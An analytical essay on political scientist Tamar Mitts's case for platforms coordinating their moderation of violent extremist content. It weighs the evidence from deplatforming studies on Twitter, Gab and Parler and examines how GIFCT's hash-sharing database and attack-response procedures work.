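# Tamar Mitts's proposals for coordinated platform governance against online extremism

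## What Mitts proposes and the reasoning behind it

Tamar Mitts is a political scientist at Columbia University who studies technology and conflict, including how violent and nonviolent movements use the internet, according to her faculty profile, Columbia SIPA's *Tamar Mitts*. In *Safe Havens for Hate*, which Princeton University Press published in March 2025, she asks why extremist groups have stayed active online through a decade of bans and removals. She argues that platforms enforce different rules and that the groups exploit the differences. She wants platforms to bring their standards closer together, at least for a narrow class of violent material.

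Content moderation means a platform's rules on what users may post and the measures that enforce them, such as removals and suspensions. Deplatforming means banning a person or group from a platform, and displacement means banned users or content moving to another platform. Convergence means platforms adopt similar moderation rules and enforcement. Mitts uses "digital resilience" for a group's ability to stay active online despite moderation. A safe haven is a platform whose weaker moderation lets an extremist group organise and recruit.

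"Extremism" is harder to define. In *How Extremist Groups Navigate the Online Ecosystem*, an interview for Columbia's school of international affairs, Mitts told Wang (2025) that she gives three definitions in the book. The broadest covers any ideas far from the majority's. She includes it because governments and companies often use it, not necessarily because she endorses it, and she acknowledges that it can make minority opinions a target. The definition she found used most often ties extremism to calls for physical harm against people or property, and her proposals stay close to that one.

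### How uneven rules keep extremist groups online

Mitts's argument starts with outside pressure. Governments and civil society press the largest companies hardest, especially those based in democracies, while smaller platforms attract less scrutiny and have fewer staff to enforce whatever rules they have. Some laws, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, also put the heaviest duties on the platforms with the most users. In *Whack-a-Mole No More*, a review of Mitts's book, Olaizola Rosenblat (2025) gives Telegram as a key example of a service that has stayed near the Act's category for the largest platforms without falling into it.

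Extremist groups then choose among platforms that differ in both size and strictness. Featherman, who reviewed the book for the *LSE Review of Books*, describes the choice as a trade-off between authenticity and impact. A group wants to publish its real message, including the violence and hatred, and it wants many people to see it. Large platforms have the audience but remove such content, while the fringe platforms that allow it have few users. A group therefore looks for the best combination of reach and tolerance rather than simply the most lenient site.

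Extremist groups can also use several sites at once. In the TIME essay *Why the Fight Against Online Extremism Keeps Failing*, Mitts describes groups that post their most incendiary material on fringe sites or encrypted apps and toned-down versions on mainstream ones, where the posts are still hateful but not enough to trigger mass removals. In 2020 the conspiracy movement QAnon took over #SaveTheChildren, the hashtag of a legitimate campaign against child trafficking, and gained members through it. The Taliban shifted its messaging from violence to governance and civilian affairs. Groups can thus reach a large audience on the mainstream platforms while organising on more lenient ones. Bans also help them recruit, because users who feel censored by a big company bring that grievance to smaller sites, where groups can exploit it.

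Mitts told Wang that the most interesting pattern in her data on more than a hundred organisations was how similar these responses were across ideologies, cultures and regions. She infers that the cause is the structure of the online environment, not the groups themselves. That inference is reasonable, but there are other possible explanations. Groups also watch and copy each other, and different groups could easily think of moving to wherever the rules are weaker on their own.

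If she is right about the structure, a crackdown by one platform can do little to the system, because it removes material only from that platform and the group shifts its effort to others. In *Banned*, an earlier study of Twitter suspensions, Mitts (2021) found that suspended users posted more hate speech on Gab, a fringe network with almost no moderation.

An invented example, not Mitts's own model, illustrates the logic. Suppose a group values a platform at its reach multiplied by the share of the group's posts that survive moderation. A large platform has a reach of 100 and 10% of the posts survive, a medium-sized one has a reach of 40 and 60% survive, and a fringe one has a reach of 5 and all of them survive.

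| Platform | At the start | Large platform halves survival on its own | Middling platform matches the large one's original 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 × 0.1 = 10 | 100 × 0.05 = 5 | 100 × 0.1 = 10 |
| Middling | 40 × 0.6 = 24 | 40 × 0.6 = 24 | 40 × 0.1 = 4 |
| Fringe | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Group's best option | 24 | 24 | 10 |

The group's best option stays at 24 however strict the large platform becomes, because the group was not relying on that platform. When the middling platform tightens its rules, the best option falls to 10. This can happen without the platforms having identical rules. Once the middling platform lets through a quarter of the posts or less, it is worth no more than 10 to the group, and tightening it further does not lower the best option. The fringe platform can refuse to take part without changing the result. On these numbers, then, coordination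 has to include the platforms of middling size and tolerance, but it can work even if some others refuse to join.

Since groups use several platforms at once, one could add the example's values instead of taking the highest, assuming that the audiences do not overlap. The total then falls from 39 to 34 when the large platform acts alone and to 19 when the middling one joins it. The ordering is unchanged, but the fringe platform that holds out now adds to the total. Its value of 5 may be too low, because a group planning an attack needs privacy and a few dozen committed people, not an audience. Olaizola Rosenblat criticises Mitts for relying on audience size when features such as private messaging and anonymity also draw extremists to a platform.

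According to the same review, large platforms may not reliably be the strict ones. X under Elon Musk has wide reach and fairly light moderation. If the large platform in the example let three-tenths of the posts through, it would be worth 30 to the group, more than any alternative. Mitts is aware of this problem and describes how X cut its trust-and-safety teams and reinstated banned extremist accounts, and how Meta rewrote its hate-speech policies to allow rhetoric it had once banned. Convergence helps only if platforms adopt the stricter standard.

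### Why platforms do not align by themselves

Tightening its rules would cost a middling platform money, and Mitts points out that smaller companies cannot hire hundreds of moderators and legal experts. The benefit, fewer places for violent groups to organise, goes mostly to other people. A company that keeps its rules loose avoids this expense and may gain users its rivals have banned. Each firm can therefore have good reason to hold back, even when all of them and the public would be better off if every firm acted. Economists and political scientists call this a collective-action problem.

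Mitts does not use that phrase in the 2021 paper, the TIME essay or the Columbia interview, but it is a reasonable reading of her argument. She writes in TIME of the "systemic incentives" behind migration between platforms, and Stabile (2025), in *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate*, notes that in the book she sees technology companies as driven mainly by profit.

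Theoretical work by others partly supports this reading. Sasaki and Langbort (2024), in *Misinformation Regulation in the Presence of Competition between Social Media Platforms*, start from the worry that a popular platform with strict rules may lose users to laxer rivals, and that its effort is futile if those users carry on elsewhere. They model the platform, a news source and the users as players with their own motives, and find conditions under which a popular platform can be strict and keep its users. These conditions depend, among other things, on how posts spread and on how large and cohesive the communities are. The model concerns misinformation, so the result applies only loosely to extremism, but it suggests that strict rules don't inevitably drive users away.

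*Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (2023) lists Gab, Parler and Truth Social among the services that set out to draw users away from Twitter or to capitalise on the communities it had banned. It also allows that a rival could instead set stricter rules to attract people who dislike the speech on the dominant platform. Mitts reports that web traffic to lenient alternatives such as Gab and Parler had risen by more than 600% by January 2021, though traffic to Gab then declined steadily while staying above its usual level.

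The collective-action reading fits some lax platforms better than others. A company that would moderate if its competitors did could gain from a common agreement. A company with three employees and no budget needs tools and money, which an agreement alone will not supply. Gab, which advertises itself as the home of free speech online, does not want the outcome the agreement is meant to secure. Profit is also not always the motive. Stabile, writing in April 2025, when Musk ran X and advised the US president, argues that control of a platform can serve political ends as well. Coordination as Mitts describes it is mostly voluntary and has little influence over such owners.

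### The proposals from 2021 to 2025

Mitts first recommended coordination between platforms in July 2021, in the closing discussion of her Twitter study. She reasoned that if moderation drives users to other platforms, coordinating enforcement as well as policy could reduce radicalisation on the fringes. Her example was the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body through which companies share data so that several can take down the same material at once. She immediately qualified the recommendation, writing that technology will always provide new places for extremists to gather and that counter-speech, in which people engage directly with those who post hate, might also be effective.

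The book, *Safe Havens for Hate*, followed on 4 March 2025. In its seventh chapter, Mitts considers whether convergence is a solution. She finds, in Olaizola Rosenblat's summary, that when several platforms align on stricter rules, extremist organisations struggle to keep official accounts but go on spreading material through unofficial ones. In the conclusion, she recommends encouraging convergence without restricting lawful speech and making moderation more legitimate in the eyes of users. The second recommendation follows from her argument about grievance, since recruiters have less grievance to exploit when users accept a ban as fair. Kirkus Reviews calls the hope "unlikely".

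Mitts makes her most specific proposal in the TIME essay, published two days after the book came out. She asks platforms to coordinate their standards "not just in vague statements but in specific enforcement protocols". A shared principle against terrorism is of little use if one company deletes an account after a single violation and another waits for ten. She limits the proposal to a "narrow slice" of content, terrorist propaganda and hate speech advocating violence, and leaves open the wider debate over harmful speech. For companies that cannot afford to build their own systems, she points to GIFCT's shared databases and to ROOST, a new initiative that offers free moderation software.

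The slice is less clearly defined than it looks. Later in the essay, the list of things that most Americans can agree on includes "hate-based harassment", which need not involve a call to violence and which platforms define quite differently. The essay's limit also differs from the one in the book's conclusion. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* protects advocacy of violence unless the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A good deal of terrorist propaganda is therefore lawful there, and a common rule against it would restrict lawful speech, though only on private platforms. Mitts cites no survey to show that Americans agree, and their agreement would not settle the matter for companies that operate worldwide. She told Wang that governments define harmful content very differently, which makes a single set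 of policies difficult even within one company.

Mitts made broader proposals in the Columbia interview of 15 May 2025. She told Wang that policymakers should stop reacting platform by platform and work towards more shared standards, more transparency and more support for smaller platforms. They should also invest in better tools, make sure that platforms use them, and help individual users understand the problem. She conceded that perfect convergence is "not realistic" and spoke of greater coordination or resource sharing instead. She named the Christchurch Call as a partial precedent. Governments and companies made that pledge after the 2019 attacks on two mosques in New Zealand. The abstract for her Stanford talk two weeks earlier, CISAC's *Safe Havens for Hate* (2025), similarly describes moderation as a public policy challenge rather than a series of isolated decisions by platforms.

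### Whether the remedies are too thin

Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that Mitts diagnoses the problem at length but discusses possible responses in just two paragraphs of her conclusion. Mitts's call for convergence faces difficulties she describes herself, and her call for legitimacy is "aspirational at best" while people disagree about what extremism is. Mitts explains the dilemma well but gives readers little idea of where to begin.

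The count is slightly unfair to the book, which spends a whole chapter testing the main remedy. But the objection still holds on how to bring that remedy about. Mitts partly answers it in the essay and the interview, where she says which content the common rules should cover, that the agreement should extend to enforcement, and that small platforms need outside help to comply. A company that already wanted to cooperate could start with these proposals.

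Neither text identifies who would draft the protocols or rule on a disputed video, or covers what happens to a platform that signs up and then does nothing. Mitts wants to make sure that platforms use the tools, but she does not say how. She comes closest in a passage of the book, quoted by Featherman, in which governments put pressure on platforms while civil society organisations work to help them collaborate. That passage assigns roles, but Mitts also traces the unevenness between platforms to government pressure, which has fallen mostly on the largest firms. Her proposal therefore depends on governments applying pressure differently from how they have so far.

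Mitts's proposals may be vague partly out of caution. Featherman observes that Mitts never fully commits to convergence as a solution, and Mitts gives reasons for her reluctance. Moderation catches harmless posts by mistake, at a higher rate for historically marginalised groups, and convergence can repeat those mistakes across platforms. Governments can stretch a label such as domestic terrorism to cover dissent. In a passage that Stabile quotes, Mitts also warns that centralised moderation can give "too much power over online speech to a small number of actors". Olaizola Rosenblat adds a worry that Mitts does not fully address, which is that uniform rules might deepen the resentment that recruiters already draw on, since being banned from every platform gives a user more reason to believe in a cartel than being banned from one.

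Mitts's main protection against mistakes and abuse is the narrow scope of the common rules. If they cover only explicit calls for violence and terrorist propaganda, a mistake or an abuse can do only limited damage. This protection depends on how the prohibited material is defined, and whoever maintains the shared list of that material will in practice decide what the definition covers.

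## What happened when platforms banned extremists separately and together

Mitts's case for coordination depends on what banned users do next and whether they struggle more when many platforms apply the same rules. She has studied separate bans, starting with Twitter's, in much more detail than shared rules.

### Twitter suspensions and hate speech on Gab

Mitts collected the public posts of 93,004 Gab users, then searched Twitter for accounts with the same screen names and found 30,444 people who had accounts on both platforms. From September 2020 to February 2021 she repeatedly queried Twitter to see which of these accounts had disappeared, and research assistants later checked the suspensions by hand. Twitter suspended 2,200 of the users in those months. Her results cover only the 745 of them who actively posted on Gab during the study. The other 1,455 may have moved to other sites or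 stopped posting. The results also leave out people who joined Gab because of a ban, since everyone in the sample already had an account there.

To measure hate speech, Mitts trained classifiers on about 124,000 posts that research assistants had labelled. The classifiers use a post's words to estimate how likely it is to belong to a category. Her index combines ten categories, including misogyny, support for white supremacy, and hostility to Black people, Jews, Muslims and immigrants. A post's score appears to be the sum of its ten probabilities, which would range from 0 to 10, because the category averages add up to the index average. The average tweet in her data scored 1.1 and the average Gab post 3.1.

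Mitts matched each banned user with an unbanned one who had posted a similar level of hate speech on Gab. She then subtracted the change among the unbanned users from the change among the banned ones, a method known as difference-in-differences, to remove whatever was happening to both groups. Her estimates for the 30 days after a ban imply these average scores:

| | Before the ban | 30 days after | Change |
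|---|---|---|---|
| Banned users | 2.624 | 3.168 | +0.544 |
| Similar unbanned users | 2.817 | 2.907 | +0.090 |
| Difference between the changes | | | 0.454 |

The difference of 0.454 is about 17% of the banned users' starting level. The standard error is 0.170, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. Most individual categories rose by similar proportions, including support for white supremacy, which rose by 19%.

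The estimated effect weakens with time, falling to 0.369 at 60 days and 0.298 at 90 days. The 90-day estimate is about 11% of the starting level and is no longer significant at the 5% level. The effect also depends on the comparison group. When Mitts used all unbanned users instead of the matched ones, the 30-day estimate dropped to 0.255, and by 90 days it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. She suggests that radicalisation on Gab takes time, because the matched estimates for the first two days are not significant. However, the one-day estimate is the largest in the comparison with all unbanned users, so the delay is not well established.

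### Whether the bans caused the rise

If Twitter tends to suspend people just as they are becoming more extreme, their posts on Gab would get worse even without a ban. Mitts argues that the timing of a suspension is close to arbitrary because the rules keep changing. For example, Twitter tolerated accounts promoting QAnon until July 2020, then began removing them. She also found no clear upward trend in the banned users' hateful tweets during the two months before suspension. On Gab, the banned users and their matches followed parallel trends until the ban.

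These checks make it less likely that users' own radicalisation determined when they were suspended, but they deal less well with events that affected everyone. Suspensions peaked in late September 2020 and early January 2021, when Twitter was running campaigns against QAnon and against accounts linked to the attack on the US Capitol. The attack prompted the January bans, and hate speech on Gab as a whole also rose significantly after it. Subtracting the unbanned users' change removes that general rise only if Mitts measured both groups over the same weeks. For the comparison with all unbanned users, she gave them randomly chosen dates in place of a suspension date. Unless those dates clustered in the same weeks as the real bans, some of the general rise in hate speech would look like an effect of being banned. An estimate that left out the two peaks would help to settle this.

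The classifiers are another weak point. Mitts reported in 2021 that they performed almost perfectly on posts held back for testing. *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming* (Buntain, Innes and colleagues, 2023), which Mitts co-wrote, used the same kind of classifier and a labelled sample of the same size, but reported much lower figures. Only 44% of the posts its classifier flagged as hateful were hateful, and it caught 48% of the hateful posts. Overall accuracy was still 94%, because most posts are harmless and easy to classify. The 2021 scores may likewise describe how well the classifiers recognised harmless posts.

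Random errors would mostly make a difference between banned and unbanned users harder to detect, but errors related to a post's subject could create a false one. The words that best predicted support for white supremacy included "trump", "america" and #maga, so a user who came to Gab to complain about the treatment of Trump supporters could score higher without writing anything hateful. Buntain and colleagues repeated their analysis with a stronger model, which scored about 88% on both measures, and found very similar trends. This supports their findings about Gab as a whole, but they did not rerun the comparison of the 745 banned users.

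Even if the rise on Gab was real, people's views may not have changed. Someone who used to split their posts between the two sites might now post on Gab the angry messages that would have gone to Twitter. Mitts acknowledges that she did not explore the mechanism. But the bans clearly affected what people posted. Banned users mentioned Twitter on Gab far more often from the day of their suspension, while unbanned users showed no such jump. One banned user wrote that he had joined Gab a while back but hadn't used it much, and that he was about to start using it more.

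In a 2022 article on the same data, Mitts and Jack Snyder, a professor of international relations at Columbia, reported that banned users published more than three times as many hateful posts on Gab as before, while similar unbanned users did not change. This is far larger than the 17%, but the two results measure different things. For the article, Mitts counted posts containing keywords associated with hate speech and white supremacy, whereas the 17% refers to the average score of a post. The article also covers 762 banned users instead of 745, and matches them on how often they tweeted and how many people they reached as well as on hateful content. A user who goes from 20 posts a month to 60, with a fifth of them hateful throughout, triples the number of hateful posts from 4 to 12 but leaves the average unchanged. Much of the threefold rise could therefore come from people posting more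 on the one site left to them. The 17% is the better guide to whether banned users became more hateful, while the threefold rise better indicates how much hateful material Gab received.

### The wider bans after 6 January 2021

After the Capitol attack in January 2021, Twitter suspended more than 70,000 accounts, Facebook removed over 20,000 groups and pages, and YouTube and TikTok also took action. Buntain and colleagues call this an unprecedented coordinated response. Gab and the video site BitChute stayed open to anyone the larger companies had banned, so the episode shows roughly what happens when the big platforms act together and the fringe ones refuse to join them.

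Daily posts on Gab more than doubled in the sample that Buntain and colleagues collected, from about 58,000 in the month before the attack to about 129,000 in the month after. By April they had fallen to about 74,000, still more than a quarter above the earlier level. Average hate speech on Gab also rose and stayed high for months. Because the researchers looked at the platform as a whole, they could not tell whether existing users became more hateful or hateful new users joined.

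Hate speech did not noticeably decline on the mainstream platforms. On Twitter, about 6.9% of posts contained hate-speech terms before the attack. That share jumped by more than half in the following week, then settled slightly above its original level. On Reddit, the share rose by about a tenth before returning to its earlier level. Some of the jump surely came from people condemning the rioters, because a keyword search also picks up criticism of hate speech. Platform-wide averages can also hide a large change in a small group.

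Buntain and colleagues draw no causal conclusions from these findings. The attack on the Capitol, a change of president and intense news coverage of the bans all fell within a few weeks, and any of them could have sent people to Gab. The Gab activity they measured was also small compared with Twitter's. Their 10% sample of Twitter averaged 38.8 million tweets a day, which implies roughly 3,000 tweets for every Gab post in their sample, even in Gab's busiest month.

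### How much of the audience follows

Britain First, a British far-right group, had 1.8 million followers on Facebook when the company banned it in March 2018. It moved to Gab and Telegram, and attracted about 12,000 followers on Gab. Follower counts probably exaggerate how much audience it lost, because many people follow a page once and never look at it again. But views also fell steeply for banned far-right video makers. Klinenberg (2022), in *Does Deplatforming Work?*, estimated that extra activity on BitChute made up for only 5.9% of the viewership they lost on YouTube, though it made up for about 65% of the lost revenue. This suggests that the few viewers who follow creators to a new platform are unusually willing to pay.

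If banned users' posts become 17% more hateful and reach 5.9% of their former audience, total exposure to their hate speech falls to roughly 7% of what it was. With the threefold rise in hateful posts instead, it falls to roughly 18%. These estimates combine figures from different platforms and different people, so they indicate only the order of magnitude. Even so, the loss of audience easily outweighs the effect of the rise in hate speech on total exposure. By this measure, a ban by one large platform does more good than Mitts's description of groups as only "temporarily displaced" would suggest.

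Mitts and Snyder distinguish exposure to extremist content from other harms. They think a ban may radicalise a hard core while sparing casual users from the hard core's posts. If the main worry is a propaganda video reaching millions, the separate bans worked fairly well. But planning an attack doesn't require a large audience, and no study described here measured whether bans make attacks more or less likely.

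An audience shrinks when it has to leave a mainstream platform for a fringe one, but it seems to shrink far less when it moves between fringe platforms. Amazon stopped hosting Parler on 11 January 2021, which took the whole site offline until 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) followed Parler's users with data from the Nielsen Company, which pays people to let it track what they do online. This tracking shows which sites people visit even if they post nothing, so it captures readers whom Mitts's method would miss. The study compared 344 active Parler users with 652 people who used other fringe sites but hardly used Parler.

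On phones, the chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day fell by 17.6 percentage points, while the chance of visiting another fringe site rose by 15.9 points. On desktop computers, the chance of visiting Parler fell by 7.4 points and the chance of visiting another fringe site rose by 10.9. The net effect on overall use of fringe social media was small and not statistically significant. The data included so few Parler users that a modest fall in overall use remains possible, and the shutdown lasted only six weeks in an exceptionally tense period.

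Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest acting against several fringe platforms at once. Their results fit Mitts's diagnosis that isolated action moves people around, but they did not test simultaneous action. The Parler case also raises a problem for coordination between platforms, since platforms like Gab are unlikely to agree to shut themselves down. It took a hosting company to remove Parler. *Bad Gateway*, a report listed in the *Deplatforming* bibliography of VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, finds that withdrawing hosting and similar services can make extremist websites less popular, especially when it happens without warning. This is consistent with the Parler result, because people who stop visiting a site can carry on elsewhere.

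A platform can also act on its own against extremists who move to it. In late 2022, members of the white supremacist Terrorgram Collective began to leave Telegram for TamTam, another messaging app, to escape removals. Stabile recounts that TamTam then took down more than a dozen of their channels. TamTam did not belong to GIFCT, and Stabile thinks close monitoring and public pressure may explain the removals.

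### What changed when platforms' rules converged

The evidence on common rules comes from Mitts's book, which uses much more data than the Twitter study. Olaizola Rosenblat writes that the book tracks 114 militant and hate organisations across 67 platforms, with case studies of the Islamic State, the Proud Boys, QAnon and the Taliban. In TIME, Mitts refers to analyses of 60 platforms, which may be a subset or a round number.

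Mitts measures a platform's moderation threshold by counting the categories of content that its terms of service or community guidelines prohibit. Platforms converge when their thresholds move closer. By this measure, organisations that faced stricter shared rules found it harder to keep official accounts and turned to unofficial ones.

Losing an official account hurts a group, though it is hard to say how much. An official account gives followers one place to find the group and a way to know that a statement is genuine. Supporters' accounts can carry the same video, but they are scattered, and followers have to work out which ones to trust. The effect of convergence therefore depends on how many people the unofficial accounts reach compared with the official ones they replace. Counting only official accounts would overstate the policy's success.

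Mitts makes a broader claim in TIME, that violent groups "find fewer safe havens" where policies really converge. Part of this is true by definition, because convergence on strict rules leaves fewer lenient platforms. The evidence on official accounts is more informative, since a group could have kept its accounts despite the rules. But that evidence is still a correlation between rules and outcomes. Platforms often tighten their rules after an attack or under government pressure, and the same events can bring arrests and closer policing that also disrupt a group.

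Olaizola Rosenblat considers the measure of moderation thresholds perhaps the book's most significant limitation, because it is based on written rules rather than enforcement. Some companies keep elaborate policies that they quietly ignore, and extremists may rely on experience or hearsay instead of reading the guidelines. A platform that prohibits twelve kinds of content but acts on only three would count as stricter than one that prohibits six and acts on all of them. Mitts acknowledges elsewhere in the book that enforcement often differs from written policy.

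This could bias her findings in either direction. If some of the platforms that converged changed their written rules without enforcing them, convergence in practice might achieve more than she found. But if the platforms that rewrote their rules also hired more moderators, the extra moderators may explain the results, and a common rulebook without them would achieve less. Either way, the objection supports Mitts's later demand that platforms coordinate enforcement as well as standards.

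Olaizola Rosenblat points out that Mitts's data leave out WhatsApp, gaming platforms and the dark web. If a group lost its accounts on several public platforms and rebuilt in private WhatsApp groups, this would look like a success for convergence in the data, even if the group had kept all its active members. Mitts herself describes such a case in the Islamic State's move from Twitter to Telegram, where encryption and privacy mattered as well as audience.

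There is less evidence on whether uniform rules would deepen resentment. Mitts and Snyder found that banned users became more than twice as likely to express frustration with moderation and anger at Twitter, and many blamed a liberal bias. Those users had lost an account on one platform. It is still unclear whether people banned from several platforms under a common rule feel more aggrieved or just give up sooner.

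### How strict moderation affected Islamist groups

Platforms police groups that the US government designates as foreign terrorist organisations, such as the Islamic State, more strictly than domestic extremists who advocate similar violence. This difference is the closest thing to a natural experiment. *Digital Aftershocks*, a New York University report (Olaizola Rosenblat and Barnes, 2025), compared how the two kinds of group behave online. Analysts monitored threats and calls for violence against American targets from March to June 2025 and for two weeks that September.

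Far-right and far-left groups operated fairly openly on Telegram and X. They typically posted their harsher material on Telegram and used X to reach a wider public through its hundreds of millions of users and its recommendation algorithm. Several accounts earned money on X from posts about killings. X had largely freed these groups from having to choose between a large audience and lenient moderation.

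The Islamist groups were much harder to find. They had moved towards decentralised services such as Rocket.Chat, open-source software that lets anyone run a private chat server, and the Islamic State had set up a hub on one of these servers, called TechHaven. Olaizola Rosenblat and Barnes conclude that terrorist designations combined with platform enforcement can force groups into smaller spaces and reduce their reach and recruitment. This is the best support for convergence outside Mitts's own work, and it comes partly from her most detailed critic. But the conclusion rests on observation, without before-and-after figures for audiences or recruits, and the analysts could not enter closed groups. The threat of prosecution may also have contributed as much as the platforms' rules.

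Decentralised services also limit what an agreement between companies can do. Whoever runs a Rocket.Chat server decides what stays on it, so an extremist group can keep its posts up by running its own server. But it still needs larger platforms to reach new people. In one week of May 2025, the analysts found posts from TechHaven shared 32 times on Telegram and twice on X. Telegram's willingness to remove such links probably affects the spread of this propaganda more than anything that happens on the servers where it first appears.

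## Industry coordination through GIFCT and ROOST

Mitts hopes to increase coordination among platforms through two bodies, GIFCT and ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), which mainly help companies find extremist material. Each company still decides what to do with that material, although Mitts wants companies to coordinate these decisions too.

### How hash-sharing works

GIFCT grew out of the effort against Islamic State propaganda. In December 2015 the European Commission launched a forum on terrorist use of the internet, and company representatives began to compare notes in the hallways of such meetings, according to *Fighting Terror with Tech* (Fink and Saltman, 2025). A year later Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube launched a shared database of known terrorist material, and in June 2017 they founded GIFCT. Naureen Chowdhury Fink is GIFCT's executive director, and Erin Saltman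 directs its membership and programmes.

The database contains hashes, strings of numbers that software computes from images or videos to identify them. Nobody can reconstruct the original from its hash. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) explains the procedure. In a hypothetical case, moderators at a video site find an Islamic State execution video. They check that it meets GIFCT's criteria, compute its hash, label it as graphic violence and add the hash to the database. They share neither the video nor any information about the user who posted it. Later, someone uploads the same video to a file-hosting service that also uses the database. The service's software computes the upload's hash, finds the match and flags the file for a moderator, who confirms the match and acts under the service's own rules.

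Adding a hash to the database does not automatically remove content from other platforms. Mitts wrote in 2021 that several companies can take a video down at about the same time, but this happens only if each company chooses to do so. Each company also decides whether to ban the uploader, how many violations to allow first and how quickly to respond. The enforcement protocols that Mitts called for in 2025 would have to cover these decisions.

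Hash-sharing also misses much of the behaviour that worries Mitts. It can recognise a known propaganda video but not a new post, and the toned-down messages that groups write for mainstream platforms would not qualify for the database anyway. It does not coordinate account bans either, even though the best evidence for convergence in her book concerns groups losing their official accounts.

At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and only 200 texts. That is about six hashes per item, presumably because edited copies of the same video produce different hashes. In a 2026 interview with the Combating Terrorism Center (CTC) at West Point, Fink said that extremists now use generative AI to alter their material at scale and evade moderation. Companies will need more hashes as it becomes easier to produce many versions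 of a video.

### Responding to livestreamed attacks

On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the murders live on Facebook. Facebook removed about 1.5 million uploads of the video in the first 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million of them before they appeared, but roughly 300,000 got onto the site at least briefly. GIFCT's database then covered only material linked to the United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, which did not include the attacker. GIFCT made an exception, and within 48 hours the database contained hashes of more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video.

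The attack also led to the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and companies that Mitts cites as a partial precedent. GIFCT's member companies helped develop its nine-point plan, which included steps for platforms to take individually and together. Later in 2019, the leaders of New Zealand and France joined the founding companies at the United Nations to announce that GIFCT would become an independent non-profit with a formal procedure for responding to attacks.

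GIFCT (2025) redesigned that procedure in September 2025, and it now has three types of response. The one for livestreams, the Perpetrator Content Incident, applies when an attacker or accomplice records the violence. GIFCT's Operating Board, made up of member companies, must approve its use. GIFCT then alerts all members and the relevant governments, and members can add hashes of the recording to the database. The other two involve sharing information but not hashes of this kind. They cover attackers who had a significant online presence but made no recording, and events where the facts are still unclear.

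For example, GIFCT activated the livestream response at 8:32 a.m. Eastern time on 16 December 2025, after a stabbing in Odintsovo, near Moscow. Members were already exchanging information by then, and by the end of the year the database held 6,652 hashes for the attack. GIFCT's running list, *Incident Response Activity*, lists seven activations for perpetrator-made content between January and 2 October 2026, compared with two in all of 2025. Attackers may be recording more of their violence, or GIFCT may be quicker to act under the new procedure.

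Stabile suggests that Mitts understates the value of this kind of cooperation because she concentrates on text posts. Livestreams and manifestos can traumatise viewers and inspire further attacks, so slowing their spread matters even if the group behind them survives online. This is a fair criticism. Companies can also agree more easily on attack videos than on most extremist material, because they rarely have a reason to defend keeping such videos up.

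The Counter Extremism Project, an advocacy group based in New York, is much less impressed. Its *GIFCT's Effectiveness In Curbing Extremist Content Online In Question* (2022) cites the racist shooting at a Buffalo supermarket that May. Twitch cut off the attacker's livestream within two minutes, but copies on other platforms drew more than three million views. The group had complained earlier, in *Content Moderation Shortcomings Are Topic Of Tech-Led Counterterrorism Initiative*, that its staff could still easily find the Christchurch video on Google Drive and the Internet Archive a year after the attack.

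The Buffalo figure shows that the video spread despite GIFCT, but not how far it would have spread otherwise. GIFCT also has no control over platforms that have not joined. The Google Drive example is harder to excuse because one of the best-known terrorist videos in the world was still available there, even though Google owns YouTube, a founding member of GIFCT.

Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who advises the Counter Extremism Project, wanted industry-wide standards for consistent and transparent removals across all platforms. Mitts asked for something close to this three years later, and GIFCT still does not provide it. Fink responds to such criticism that companies first had to agree on which harms to address and how to classify them, and that people underestimate this "hard won" agreement. A common rule does need shared definitions, but nine years after GIFCT's founding, its members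 agree on how to describe the worst material and still have no common rule for handling it.

### Membership, money and the loss of X

GIFCT has grown from four members to 39. Seven companies joined in 2025: Anthropic, GitHub, Roblox, Snap, SoundCloud, TikTok and 4D Hype. Members must publicly prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity, let users report content and appeal decisions, and publish regular transparency reports. They must also commit to respecting human rights, be open to new technical tools and support civil society groups that challenge extremism.

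These conditions alone make platforms somewhat more alike, at least in their written policies. A company with no rule against terrorism has to write one, which would raise its moderation threshold as Mitts measures it. GIFCT's staff help applicants draft policies and look for terrorist material on their platforms, free of charge. In 2025, three of the companies they advised published their first transparency reports. For a small firm without a legal department, this help may be more useful than the database.

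Companies can join GIFCT without using its hash-sharing database, and figures for the past two years suggest that membership is growing faster than hash-sharing. The 2024 figures come from GIFCT (2025).

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 33 | 39 |
| Services using the database or connecting to it | 24 | 23 |
| Hashes | about 2.3 million | about 2.4 million |
| Distinct images, videos and texts | about 408,000 | about 408,000 |
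| Hashes with feedback from other members | about 2% | about 2% |
| Financial contributions during the year | $3.2 million | $3.8 million |

None of the seven newcomers is among the 23 services. Telegram and Gab are not on the list either, so the database does not cover two of the platforms where banned groups have regrouped. X is the only service that dropped off the list.

X left GIFCT in stages. In April 2025, Stabile noted reports that X had quit the board in late 2024, and GIFCT's report for 2024 lists only Meta, Microsoft and YouTube as board members. X was still listed as a database user at that point. According to GIFCT, X gave up its membership in 2025 to focus on its internal trust and safety work. Fink told CTC that GIFCT was grateful for X's contributions and hoped to work with it again. This diplomatic reply does not address how a voluntary body can influence a founding company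 that has lost interest.

Stabile's larger concern is that small members depend on the big ones to find material. If the big companies cut their safety teams and contribute fewer hashes, the database will gradually become less useful to everyone. The table is consistent with this. The number of distinct items rose by 38,000 in 2024 but hardly changed in 2025, even though members added about 123,500 hashes. Many of the new hashes may therefore be further versions of files the database already covered. But members also delete hashes, so removals could be hiding new material. GIFCT does not break the total down by company, and Stabile points out that only YouTube reports how many hashes it contributes.

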